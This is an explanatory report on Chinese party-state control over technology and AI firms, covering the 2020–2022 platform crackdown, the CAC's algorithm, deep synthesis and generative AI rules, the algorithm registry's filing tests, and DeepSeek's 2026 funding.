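# China's party-state control over AI companies

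## The crackdown on internet platforms, 2020–2022

China's party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, has shown repeatedly since late 2020 that it can overrule the country's largest technology companies. Several of those companies now build AI, which makes China a leading case in the debate over whether advanced AI will strengthen states or shift power to the firms that develop it. Chinese officials halted the world's largest share listing two days before it was due, which anyone who expects companies to prevail has to explain. Anyone who cites the halt as evidence that states will prevail also has to show that it benefited the Chinese state.

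"State power" covers three things, and a government can have plenty of one while losing another. Command over firms is a government's ability to make companies obey. Political control is its ability to manage information and unrest at home. National capability is the country's technological and economic strength relative to its rivals.

Four agencies took part in the crackdown. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, oversees financial stability and licenses payment companies. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces competition law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data. It is both a Party and a government body, and Xi Jinping, the Party's leader, chairs the commission above it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, played a small part. It had previously handled some competition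 cases, and its influence on AI policy grew from 2023.

The crackdown targeted platform companies, firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Didi whose online services connect large numbers of users, sellers or workers. In 2021 the five largest had a combined market value of $1.87 trillion, about 10.5% of China's GDP, according to City University of Hong Kong's *Regulating Big Tech in China*. They had grown that big under light supervision. In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang attributes this leniency to backing from the top leadership, lobbying by the companies, and regulators' reluctance to be the ones who threatened growth.

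### Ant, Alibaba and Didi

The crackdown began with Ant Group, which Alibaba had spun off in 2014. Ant ran the payment service Alipay and offered small loans and investment products. It presented itself as a technology company and so avoided many of the rules that apply to banks. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong in early November 2020, at an expected valuation of more than $310 billion. The securities regulator had approved the listing in about two months. The central bank was much warier, because Ant's lending competed with the state banks, and in September it had moved to bring companies like Ant under its supervision as financial holding companies.

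On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant, told a financial summit in Shanghai that traditional financial rules did not suit internet finance and stifled innovation. About a week later the committee coordinating China's financial regulators held an emergency meeting. The matter reportedly went up to Xi, who ordered a halt. On 2 November regulators summoned Ant's executives and published draft limits on online microlending. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, citing a change in the regulatory environment. At that stage Ant's penalty was the lost listing, with no fine. The central bank then used its new leverage. According to Zhang, it told Ant to undo improper links between Alipay and its other financial products, and apparently pressed Ant to hand oversight of its data to a credit-scoring company in which state firms would hold shares.

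SAMR raided Alibaba on December 24th, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, over a practice that Chinese merchants knew as "choose one out of two", under which they could sell on Alibaba's sites or a rival's, but not both. JD.com, the rival in question, had complained to regulators as early as 2015 and gone to court in 2017.

The decision of 10 April 2021 stuck closely to the Anti-Monopoly Law. Article 17 forbids a dominant company from restricting whom its trading partners deal with unless it can justify doing so, so SAMR first had to establish that Alibaba was dominant, which it did in a 24-page document. SAMR calculated that Alibaba took more than 70% of the combined service revenue of China's ten largest online retail platforms, and that its turnover made up more than 60% of the country's online retail sales from 2015 to 2019, according to TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity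 and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021). The law allowed a fine of between 1% and 10% of annual revenue, according to *Alibaba antitrust investigation* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned. SAMR chose 4%, which resulted in a record fine for a Chinese competition case. Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019 were 455.712 billion yuan, so the fine was 18.228 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, according to Mondaq's *Alibaba Fined 18.2 Billion Yuan for Monopoly*.

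According to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, SAMR presented its objections on 6 April, Alibaba waived its right to comment, mount a defence or ask for a hearing, and SAMR fined it four days later. SAMR also attached a guidance letter with sixteen requests that went well beyond the offence, covering matters such as data protection, consumer disputes and merchants' fees. The letter was not legally binding, yet Alibaba had to confirm its compliance for three years. SAMR and other regulators then gave thirty-three more technology companies a month to review their own conduct and submit plans to correct any problems.

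The ride-hailing company Didi provoked the CAC by listing in New York at the end of June 2021, after the CAC had reportedly urged it to delay and check its data security first. The listing raised $4.4 billion. Two days later, on 2 July, the CAC announced a cybersecurity review. It then barred new users from registering and had the app pulled from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. Before then, the uncertainty had at one point wiped out more than 80% of its market value, according to Asia Business Daily's *China imposes 1.5 trillion won fine on Didi Chuxing*.

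On 21 July 2022, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president 1 million yuan each. *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022) translates the announcement and an unnamed official's answers to reporters. The official listed sixteen violations involving 64.7 billion items of personal information, including 107 million facial-recognition records and nearly 12 million screenshots taken from users' photo albums. The official also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and of handling data in ways that endangered national security, but declined to give details of the security findings. Neither the announcement nor the exchange with reporters mentioned Didi's New York listing.

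The CAC cited three laws in fining Didi $1.2 billion, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The last of these allows fines of up to 5% of annual revenue, and Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts Didi's fine at more than 4%. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Mingli Shi objected that the CAC had applied laws retroactively, since two of the three took effect only in late 2021 and the conduct began in 2015. The CAC official's implicit answer was that the violations had continued up to the day of the decision. Shi also noted that the personal information law gives the CAC a coordinating role and leaves enforcement to government departments, yet the CAC alone signed the decision. Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School complained that the CAC never explained how it had arrived at the sum, so other companies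 had to guess what had triggered it.

By the time the campaign paused in mid-2022, Chinese technology firms had lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Some of the loss came from a dispute between American and Chinese officials over how much US-listed Chinese companies had to disclose, which made investors price in the chance of forced delistings. Still, the total gives a rough idea of how much the leadership was willing to let shareholders lose.

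### Why three regulators acted so differently

Ant lost its listing almost overnight, Alibaba received a reasoned judgment, and Didi waited a year for a very large fine, with the key findings withheld. One explanation for these differences begins with a reorganisation the Party launched in March 2018, which affected more than eighty central and state departments. Before then, several agencies shared each field of regulation. They bargained with one another, competed for attractive cases and passed awkward ones to each other, and companies exploited the gaps. The reorganisation gathered authority within each field separately rather than creating a single regulator for platforms, a pattern that scholars of China's bureaucracy call "domain-specific centralization". On this account, how centralised a field became depends on how many agencies can block a decision, how freely the lead agency decides,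 and how tightly the Party and the government are joined in that field.

Financial regulation was the least centralised area. A merger of the banking and insurance regulators cut the number of agencies with a veto from four to three, and a committee was meant to coordinate them, but the securities regulator and the central bank still had different aims. The securities regulator approved Ant's listing while the central bank was preparing to restrict the company. Nothing forced a decision between them until someone senior enough intervened, which made the action against Ant abrupt.

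The 2018 reform merged three antitrust enforcement teams, including one at the NDRC, into SAMR. Many of the leading posts went to officials from an older market regulator that tended to follow procedure. The antitrust bureau was now the only antitrust enforcer, but as a unit inside an ordinary government ministry it had little political standing of its own. Some scholars credit this combination for the evidence, legal reasoning and mid-range fine in the Alibaba decision.

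The reform went furthest in data security, where it placed the CAC directly under the Party's Central Committee and made it the only agency able to block a decision. As a Party organ, the CAC is also not subject to many of the transparency rules that bind ministries. It could act against Didi within two days and withhold much of its reasoning.

The account explains why JD.com's complaint went nowhere in 2015, when about a dozen officials at one of three rival agencies handled such cases. It also fits platform labour, where responsibility stayed scattered and orders from the top produced little enforcement. It treats the reform only as a precondition for the crackdown and attributes the decision to act to the leadership.

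But the explanation based on agency structure rests on one prominent case per field, and differences in urgency and perceived defiance could explain much of the same variation. Ant and Didi each had a listing date, and officials saw both as defiant, Ant because of Ma's speech and Didi because it ignored a warning. Alibaba's exclusivity terms had been in place for years, so SAMR faced no deadline and had time to write a 24-page decision. Zhang offers a rival explanation that puts less weight on agency structure. In her model, a few leaders hold power but lack information. Regulators hold back until a problem becomes a crisis, then overreact together once they get the signal to act. This explains the swing from lax to harsh regulation fairly well, but it explains the differences between agencies less well.

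### What the leadership wanted

Scholars disagree about the motive for the crackdown. Many Chinese scholars emphasize the companies' conduct, arguing that monopolistic practices, lax handling of data and harsh treatment of drivers and couriers gave China the same reasons to act that regulators in Europe and the United States were citing. Others argue that private firms had become a threat to the Party's hold on power, and point out that the campaign came in the run-up to the 2022 Party congress.

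Another explanation for the crackdown is that the Party wanted to reduce inequality, a goal it promoted under the slogan "common prosperity". The companies acted as if they believed this. Alibaba promised billions of dollars to lower merchants' costs, and Tencent set aside around $7.7 billion for social and environmental projects. A further explanation is rivalry with the United States, which made officials distrust companies with foreign shareholders and gave them a reason to shift investment from shopping apps to semiconductors, batteries and biotechnology.

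These readings overlap, but they imply somewhat different campaigns. If monopoly had been the main concern, market structure should have changed, and mostly it did not. SAMR blocked one merger between two game-streaming companies that Tencent already controlled or partly controlled. But Zhang observes that when SAMR reviewed Tencent Music's purchase of a close competitor, it ended some exclusive deals with record labels and left the combined company intact. A drive against private ownership would have produced nationalisations, and Council on Economic Policies' *Does Fintech Promote Entrepreneurship?* found no evidence that the leadership intended any. In December 2022 the Party's annual economic conference again promised to support platform companies. The two harshest interventions fell on firms that had publicly crossed officials, which suggests that asserting authority over companies mattered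 at least as much as any economic goal, although two cases are thin evidence of what leaders were thinking. Brussee's *Didi fine marks new phase in Beijing's rectification of tech sector* reads the Didi fine as mainly about national security, which is compatible with this interpretation.

### What happened to start-ups

SAMR's guidelines for the platform economy took effect on 7 February 2021 and covered exclusive dealing, discriminatory pricing, platforms favouring their own products, and acquisitions. Officials had promised that the campaign would weaken the largest platforms' hold on the market, which should have drawn in new companies and investors. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2025) found instead that entry by new companies and investment in them fell.

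The study divided 168 industries into 41 that were heavily exposed to Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Meituan or Didi before the guidelines and 127 that were not. An industry counted as exposed if one of these six companies had its core business or a subsidiary there, or had invested in one of the industry's leading firms. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group changed. Shocks that affect all industries equally, such as a slowdown or a holiday, cancel out. If the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the remaining gap is the effect of the policy.

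The team's 2023 working paper, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, contains the raw averages, which show how this works. An exposed industry drew 3.43 venture investments a month in the year before the guidelines and 3.08 in the year after, leaving out money from the six platforms themselves. An unexposed industry went from 3.84 to 5.18. The effect is the first change minus the second:

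(3.08 − 3.43) − (5.18 − 3.84) = −1.69 investments per industry per month.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, a summary by Rong and colleagues of their published work, reports regression estimates that monthly investments in exposed industries fell 22.66% relative to the others, and the entry of new firms fell 17.37%. (The working paper gave 26.73% and 18.72%, but it read coefficients from a logarithmic regression directly as percentages. The correct conversions are about 23.5% and 17.1%, close to the published figures.) The decline was mostly in early-stage funding. Founders who did start companies tended to avoid business models that resembled the big platforms', which fits the researchers' view that people feared what regulators might object to next.

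The result held up in the working paper's robustness checks. The two groups had followed nearly parallel trends before February 2021. In 500 placebo tests, each treating 41 randomly chosen industries as the exposed ones, the average effect was close to zero. Excluding the education industries, which a separate ban on private tutoring had severely damaged in July 2021, weakened the estimate for new firms but did not eliminate it.

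The "fall" in investment is relative. In absolute terms, investment in the exposed industries barely changed, while investment in the rest boomed. If investors moved money from one group to the other, the comparison counts the move twice, as a loss in one and a gain in the other, and overstates the harm to the economy as a whole. Rong and colleagues see no sign that the money went abroad, but it could have moved within China. The working paper's "before" year starts in February 2020, during the first Covid outbreak, and includes the Ant suspension and the raid on Alibaba. Its "after" year includes the action against Didi. The estimates therefore probably capture the crackdown as a whole more than the guidelines in particular. They also stop in early 2022, and Rong and colleagues call their findings short-term.

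For AI, the most important detail is which industries the study covers. The working paper left out 16 industries favoured by Made in China 2025, the government's plan for advanced manufacturing, whose priorities include next-generation information technology and robotics. The published study covers the same number of industries, 168, so it very likely leaves out the same 16. Adding them back barely changed the results, which supports the findings on shopping, games and food delivery. But this check gives no separate estimate for the favoured industries, and the main figures cannot show that the crackdown deprived AI start-ups of money. If anything, a boom in industries not exposed to the crackdown is what one would expect if the state had succeeded in pushing capital towards technologies it cared about more.

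### Zhang's two verdicts

Zhang released the first version of *Agility Over Stability* as a working paper in July 2021, less than a month into the Didi review. She already held that the campaign had "significantly bolstered" the state's regulatory capacity in finance, competition and data, and that it had given the government great leverage to push companies towards cutting-edge technology and away from foreign stock markets. The 2022 article kept both claims and added evidence. SAMR's antitrust bureau rose to vice-ministerial rank in November 2021, with reported plans to grow from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. The CAC, which was also writing its first rules for recommendation algorithms, became the gatekeeper for data-rich companies that wanted to list abroad.

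By April 2024 she sounded very different, saying in an interview in The Strategist, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* (2024), that the crackdown had yielded "few, if any, positive outcomes". She said it had not brought in a wave of new competitors, seemed to have entrenched the old ones, and had badly damaged investors' confidence in consumer technology.

The two verdicts are more compatible than they seem. The early one was mostly about what the state could now make companies do, and the 2022 article already warned that the campaign had left data monopolies, closed ecosystems and the buying-up of start-ups largely untouched. The later one is about whether anyone was better off. In 2024 Zhang still described the state's reach as growing, through "golden shares" (stakes that government-backed funds or companies take in key subsidiaries, which give them influence over content and business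 decisions) and through its ability to steer private investors towards hard technology. She told the South China Morning Post, in *Beijing's intervention in Chinese markets, including tech, could strangle economic dynamism*, that redirecting resources seemed a good intention but had many unintended consequences. She also expected the cycle to repeat. Regulators had by then become lenient towards AI companies, and she thought this leniency could lead to the next crisis.

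## Rules for algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, 2021–2023

While the crackdown was punishing companies for past conduct, the CAC also began writing rules on how companies could run their algorithms in future. The three binding ones cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (the Chinese legal term for text, images, audio or video that algorithms generate or alter) and generative AI. All three grew out of official worries about what people see online, though each also includes protections for workers, consumers or users.

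### Recommendation algorithms

The first rule grew out of a dispute over Toutiao, a news app made by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and shouldn't push values on its readers. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, replied the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the founder apologised. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story and feared losing that ability because Toutiao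 had handed the choice to an algorithm.

The CAC signed the rule on 31 December 2021, together with SAMR, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It took effect on 1 March 2022. Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy" and have staff adjust lists of top searches and hot topics to fit official values. The rule also protects users from the platforms by letting them switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. Companies may not set unreasonably different prices for different customers. The final version added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, probably at SAMR's request, since SAMR joined as a signatory only after the draft.

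The CAC's draft of August 2021 included a clause requiring companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the clause was a response to a long investigation that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020, and to the outcry over it. The article was about couriers for Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98% of the food delivery market. The companies' algorithms had cut delivery times so far that couriers ran red lights to keep up, and some died. An engineering manager at one of the companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan stated in a filing that its system now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. It's doubtful how much this improved couriers' lives. The state also suppressed workers who organised for themselves. Police often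 detained strike leaders, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021.

### Deep synthesis

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when a video that swapped an actress's face into a clip from a 1994 television series went viral. In August, the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC hastily issued a rule on audiovisual services that November, but its scope was vague. The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security issued the fuller deep synthesis rule on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

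Most of its duties concern controlling content. Providers may not produce or spread "fake news", must review users' prompts and the results, and must register users under their real names. All generated content must carry a digital watermark, plus a visible label if it might mislead the public. The main protection for individuals is weaker, since providers only have to remind users who edit someone's face or voice to get that person's consent.

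Until 2020, Chinese officials and newspapers used the word "deepfakes". Tencent, which owns film, streaming and games businesses that stood to gain from synthetic media, had an interest in a friendlier term. In a May 2020 report, its in-house think tank called "deepfake" an unscientific label for the whole technology, proposed "deep synthesis" instead and urged governments not to rush into regulation. Chinese state media had never used the new term before the report. In January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft rules.

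Sheehan couldn't establish whether Tencent lobbied for the term or regulators picked it up themselves. He also points out that the relabelling may have backfired. Officials had worried mainly about face-swapping, but Tencent's report described a much wider range of uses, including generated text. The CAC adopted the wide definition along with the term, so Tencent may have ended up with a milder rule that covered far more of its business.

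### Generative AI and the softened draft

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rule. The rule covered generated text, but it was designed with deepfakes in mind, and labels do little to stop a chatbot from giving politically unwelcome answers. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final Interim Measures came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies also signed the final text: the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

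The hardest requirement to meet in the April draft was that generated content be true, because language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and no developer knew how to prevent this entirely. The table compares the draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, with the final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

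| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4(4)) | Providers take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and reliable, depending on the type of service (Art. 4(5)) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7(4)) | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities (Art. 7(4)) |
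| Unacceptable output | Filter it, and retrain or otherwise prevent a repeat within three months (Art. 15) | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service for breaches of law, business ethics or social virtue (Art. 19) | Act against illegal use only, with warnings and limits as options, and report it (Art. 14) |
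| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None, though regulators can suspend a service (Art. 21) |

The final text changed the accuracy duties from guaranteeing a result to making a reasonable effort, but it hardly changed the political duties. Providers still have to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, and the new duty to report illegal content and illegal users to the authorities is stricter than the draft. The final text also weakened protection for users by dropping the draft's ban on profiling them based on what they typed in, though it kept duties to prevent discrimination, protect personal information, limit minors' overreliance on chatbots and handle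 complaints.

The final text also exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Many commentators read this as a major concession, but it may have been partly a clarification. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, written before the final version, argued that the usual English translation of the draft was misleading and that the Chinese text already applied only to services for the public.

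It is unclear how far companies brought about the changes. Sun and Zeng report that industry representatives and lawyers questioned whether it was technically feasible to ensure that training data was authentic, since so much of it comes from the open internet. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that really could sway public opinion, as Article 17 now does. Companies including Baidu and SenseTime were meanwhile helping a think tank under the industry ministry write technical standards for generative AI. This is all consistent with successful lobbying, but Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the final text as a compromise between the CAC and other departments that wanted AI to grow. The two explanations are hard to separate, since those departments may well have been arguing on the companies' behalf.

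### Who makes the rules

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the making of AI regulations as a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a change in the world, such as the success of Toutiao or ChatGPT, creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities then shape how officials understand it. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about remedies in the "world of ideas". Finally, party and state agencies bargain over the text. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it sometimes asks outsiders to draft parts of it.

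Sheehan also ranks the state's goals. The first is to control information and preserve the political stability that the Party thinks depends on it. The second is to deal with AI's social and economic effects, and the third is to help China lead the world in AI. He treats leadership in regulating AI as a minor bonus. As evidence, he cites the state's choice to target recommendation algorithms first. They barely featured in international debates about AI, and the rule on them doesn't contain the term "artificial intelligence".

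Sheehan's most surprising finding is that Xi Jinping didn't appear to direct these rules in detail. Xi had personally stopped Ant's listing, but state media never described him as steering the AI regulations, though they often describe him that way in other fields. The rules also lack the uncompromising tone of policies he is known to have shaped, and Sheehan could trace many provisions to academics and think tanks. This is indirect evidence about a mostly private process, and Sheehan words his conclusion cautiously. Xi could still have had a great deal of influence. In 2018 he said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and Sheehan is confident that no agency would contradict a wish Xi had expressed.

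### From filing to launch

The recommendation rule also created the algorithm registry, a CAC database in which companies must file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. China has long kept registries of everything from construction projects to books, mostly as simple records. The idea for an algorithm registry may have come from a Chinese legal scholar, who called for one in 2016, or from New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies, which an expert mentioned while advising the CAC. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of a meeting at which the officials who ran the registry understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors.

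The registry has since become something close to a licensing system. The original rule gives providers ten working days after starting a service to file. Once generative AI arrived in 2023, regulators began withholding acceptance of filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe, although the new rule hadn't changed the filing procedure.

None of the regulations defines which services can influence public opinion, but in practice the filing requirement for such services covers every AI service open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). A start-up that trains its own language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot has to file twice.

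The start-up files its algorithm online. It uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, and a signed commitment to comply. It explains its data sources, the model's design, how users reach the chatbot and how it protects minors. It also completes a security self-assessment on a CAC template written for generative AI services.

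For the model filing, a company has to deal with the CAC's local office in person. It also submits its user agreement, its rules for workers who label data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Several rounds of consultation and testing follow. Pi and colleagues could find no explicit legal basis for this procedure.

The pass marks come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published in February 2024. They start with the training data:

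- If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the start-up can't use that source.
- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- Where software does the checking, it must cover at least 10% of the data, and the pass mark rises to 98%.

(The first two tests probably explain why accounts of the October 2023 draft disagree. Sheehan gives the limit on bad data as 4%, while Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* gives 5%.)

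The start-up then writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, from subversion to copyright infringement, and tests the chatbot on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The start-up also draws at least 300 questions from a set that the chatbot should refuse and at least 300 from a set that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses every question about China. Because the company writes its own questions, the rigor of the tests depends a good deal on how closely the local office examines them.

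If the CAC accepts the filing, it issues a filing number, which some app stores now require before they list an app. After the launch, the start-up has ten working days to report any change to what it filed. Baidu had fully opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public by September 2023, after filing and receiving government approval.

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has since taken over as the benchmark. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It largely repeats the 2024 document but has higher status, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), says it is unclear whether the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

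Many companies build their services on another company's model. In *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example*, Pi (2024) objects that the Interim Measures make these companies responsible for preventing discrimination in training data they have never seen. The earlier deep synthesis rule distinguished service providers from the companies supplying the technology, but the Interim Measures call them all "providers".

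### What the registry reveals

By November 2025 the registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities. About 87% of the entries concerned generative AI, and 76% of the entities had filed only one algorithm. Tencent had filed the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. Pi and colleagues use these figures to map the industry. The figures show how quickly public AI services multiplied from mid-2023, but they are a poor guide to which companies matter. DeepSeek, whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had two entries. Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, which gives companies a reason to file regardless of demand for the product.

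For each algorithm, the CAC publishes only its name and category, the company, the product, its purpose and the filing number. It releases these details in batches of Word documents, with no way to search them. It doesn't publish the self-assessments or test results, so outsiders can't tell whether a company's answers were true or whether anyone checked them. Because the lists contain only approved filings, they don't show how many companies failed or gave up.

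The British register gives the public a good deal of information about the government's algorithms, whereas China's system lets the government learn about companies' algorithms and block them. The British register covers central government and some other public bodies, and by 2025 it had about eighty detailed records that anyone could search. But nobody verifies the records, and a department that doesn't register a tool faces no penalty. A 2022 entry on a police tool for predicting domestic abuse says that an impact assessment would be done before deployment. By 2025 the police had not added the assessment or updated the entry to show that they had put the tool on hold.

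### Do the rules hold back AI?

Zhang argues that the Interim Measures speed up Chinese AI, and that their main function is to signal support for the industry. Chinese officials and judges answer to their superiors, so they study new laws for clues about what the leadership wants. When a harsh draft becomes a mild law, officials learn to go easy on the industry and investors learn that it's safer to put money in. The signal is more credible than a speech because seven agencies with different interests had to agree on the measures. Zhang sees a precedent in the E-Commerce Law, whose 2017 draft had eight provisions on data protection. Most were dropped after technology companies lobbied, and investors took this as a sign of official support.

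She adds that the Interim Measures offer the public little protection. For example, they require companies to respect intellectual property but don't define infringement in model training, and much of the rest repeats existing law. Her criticism seems right for the 2023 text, particularly after the ban on profiling was dropped, but it would be too harsh on the 2021 rule, which gave users new rights and made delivery companies change their software. Sheehan argues instead that the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but none from the party-state.

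The evidence for the signal itself is weaker. Zhang infers it from the wording of the law and the politics around it, and doesn't measure whether investment rose. She also concedes that a law labelled "interim" is a weak promise. She claims that the final text significantly lightens the burden on small start-ups because only services able to influence public opinion need approval, but this is hard to reconcile with the finding that in practice every public chatbot needs it.

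Even so, it is hard to argue that the rules stifled the industry, since the registry contained around 3,900 entries for generative AI services by November 2025. The rules apply to services released to the public and exempt research and internal use. Chinese start-ups had to spend time satisfying the CAC, but in return they didn't have to compete with OpenAI for Chinese users. In early 2023 regulators told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Pi found no foreign provider active in the market.

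The rules focus on the content that models generate. Zhang expects regulators to enforce the other requirements lightly and worries, as she did in her 2024 interview, that this leniency could lead to serious accidents.

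## From support to national-security controls, 2023–2026

### Why Beijing loosened its hold

The softened Interim Measures were part of a wider change in policy. Before ChatGPT, many in the Party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and Chinese researchers published more AI papers than those of any other country. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan describe in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper how ChatGPT ended that belief just as the economy was faltering. Growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. There were also street protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022.

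In October 2022 the US government added to the alarm by restricting sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large models. In Beijing, the controls looked at the time like a threat to the whole industry. The early damage turned out to be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits.

The leadership responded by putting growth first. It postponed a comprehensive AI law and gave the NDRC, the planning agency, a larger part in AI policy. The NDRC signed the Interim Measures second, behind only the CAC, and Chinese officials read the order of signatures on a regulation as a ranking. The NDRC also promoted a new requirement that agencies assess how proposed rules would affect the economy, particularly business confidence. The CAC kept its authority over content, but an influential agency now examined the economic effects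 of each rule.

Enforcement was light. Regulators cleared eleven companies within two weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect, Zhang told The Wire China in spring 2024, and had not investigated a single one for data violations. According to Singer and Sheehan, 238 generative AI services completed their filings in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. (These totals are far below the registry's thousands of entries, probably because they count only the more demanding model filing.)

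Two further reasons had little to do with growth targets. One was that regulators remembered the crackdown and feared causing another slump. Zhang cites the draft video game rules of December 2023, to which the market reacted very badly even though lawyers had already seen earlier versions and the agency apparently just wanted to finish a task before the year ended. The other reason is that chatbots may be less of a political threat than officials first assumed. From the Party's point of view, a chatbot that makes an error about Taiwan misinforms one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

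### DeepSeek and the state

DeepSeek began as a side project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. R1 performed about as well as the best American models. On 17 February Xi met leading entrepreneurs, and Liang sat prominently alongside Huawei's founder (Lin 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*). Jack Ma also attended, a little over four years after Xi stopped Ant's listing. Local governments and state-owned companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models.

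Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets. DeepSeek still had no outside shareholders at the time, so the state was controlling whom its people could meet and where they could travel without owning a stake in the company.

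In early June 2026, Lin wrote that DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund. He took this as a sign that the party-state was drawing in a company that had once avoided state money to protect its global ambitions. Others expected the "Big Fund", the state's semiconductor fund, to lead. Neither fund led the round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, put in about 20 billion yuan of the roughly 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) raised. The largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

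The National AI Fund took only a small stake in DeepSeek, about 0.28%, according to company records cited in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A partnership set up for the other investors held 8.52%. Tencent owned just over a third of it, giving Tencent an indirect stake of about 2.8%, ten times the fund's. At the reported valuation of 400 billion yuan, the fund's shares were worth roughly 1.1 billion yuan.

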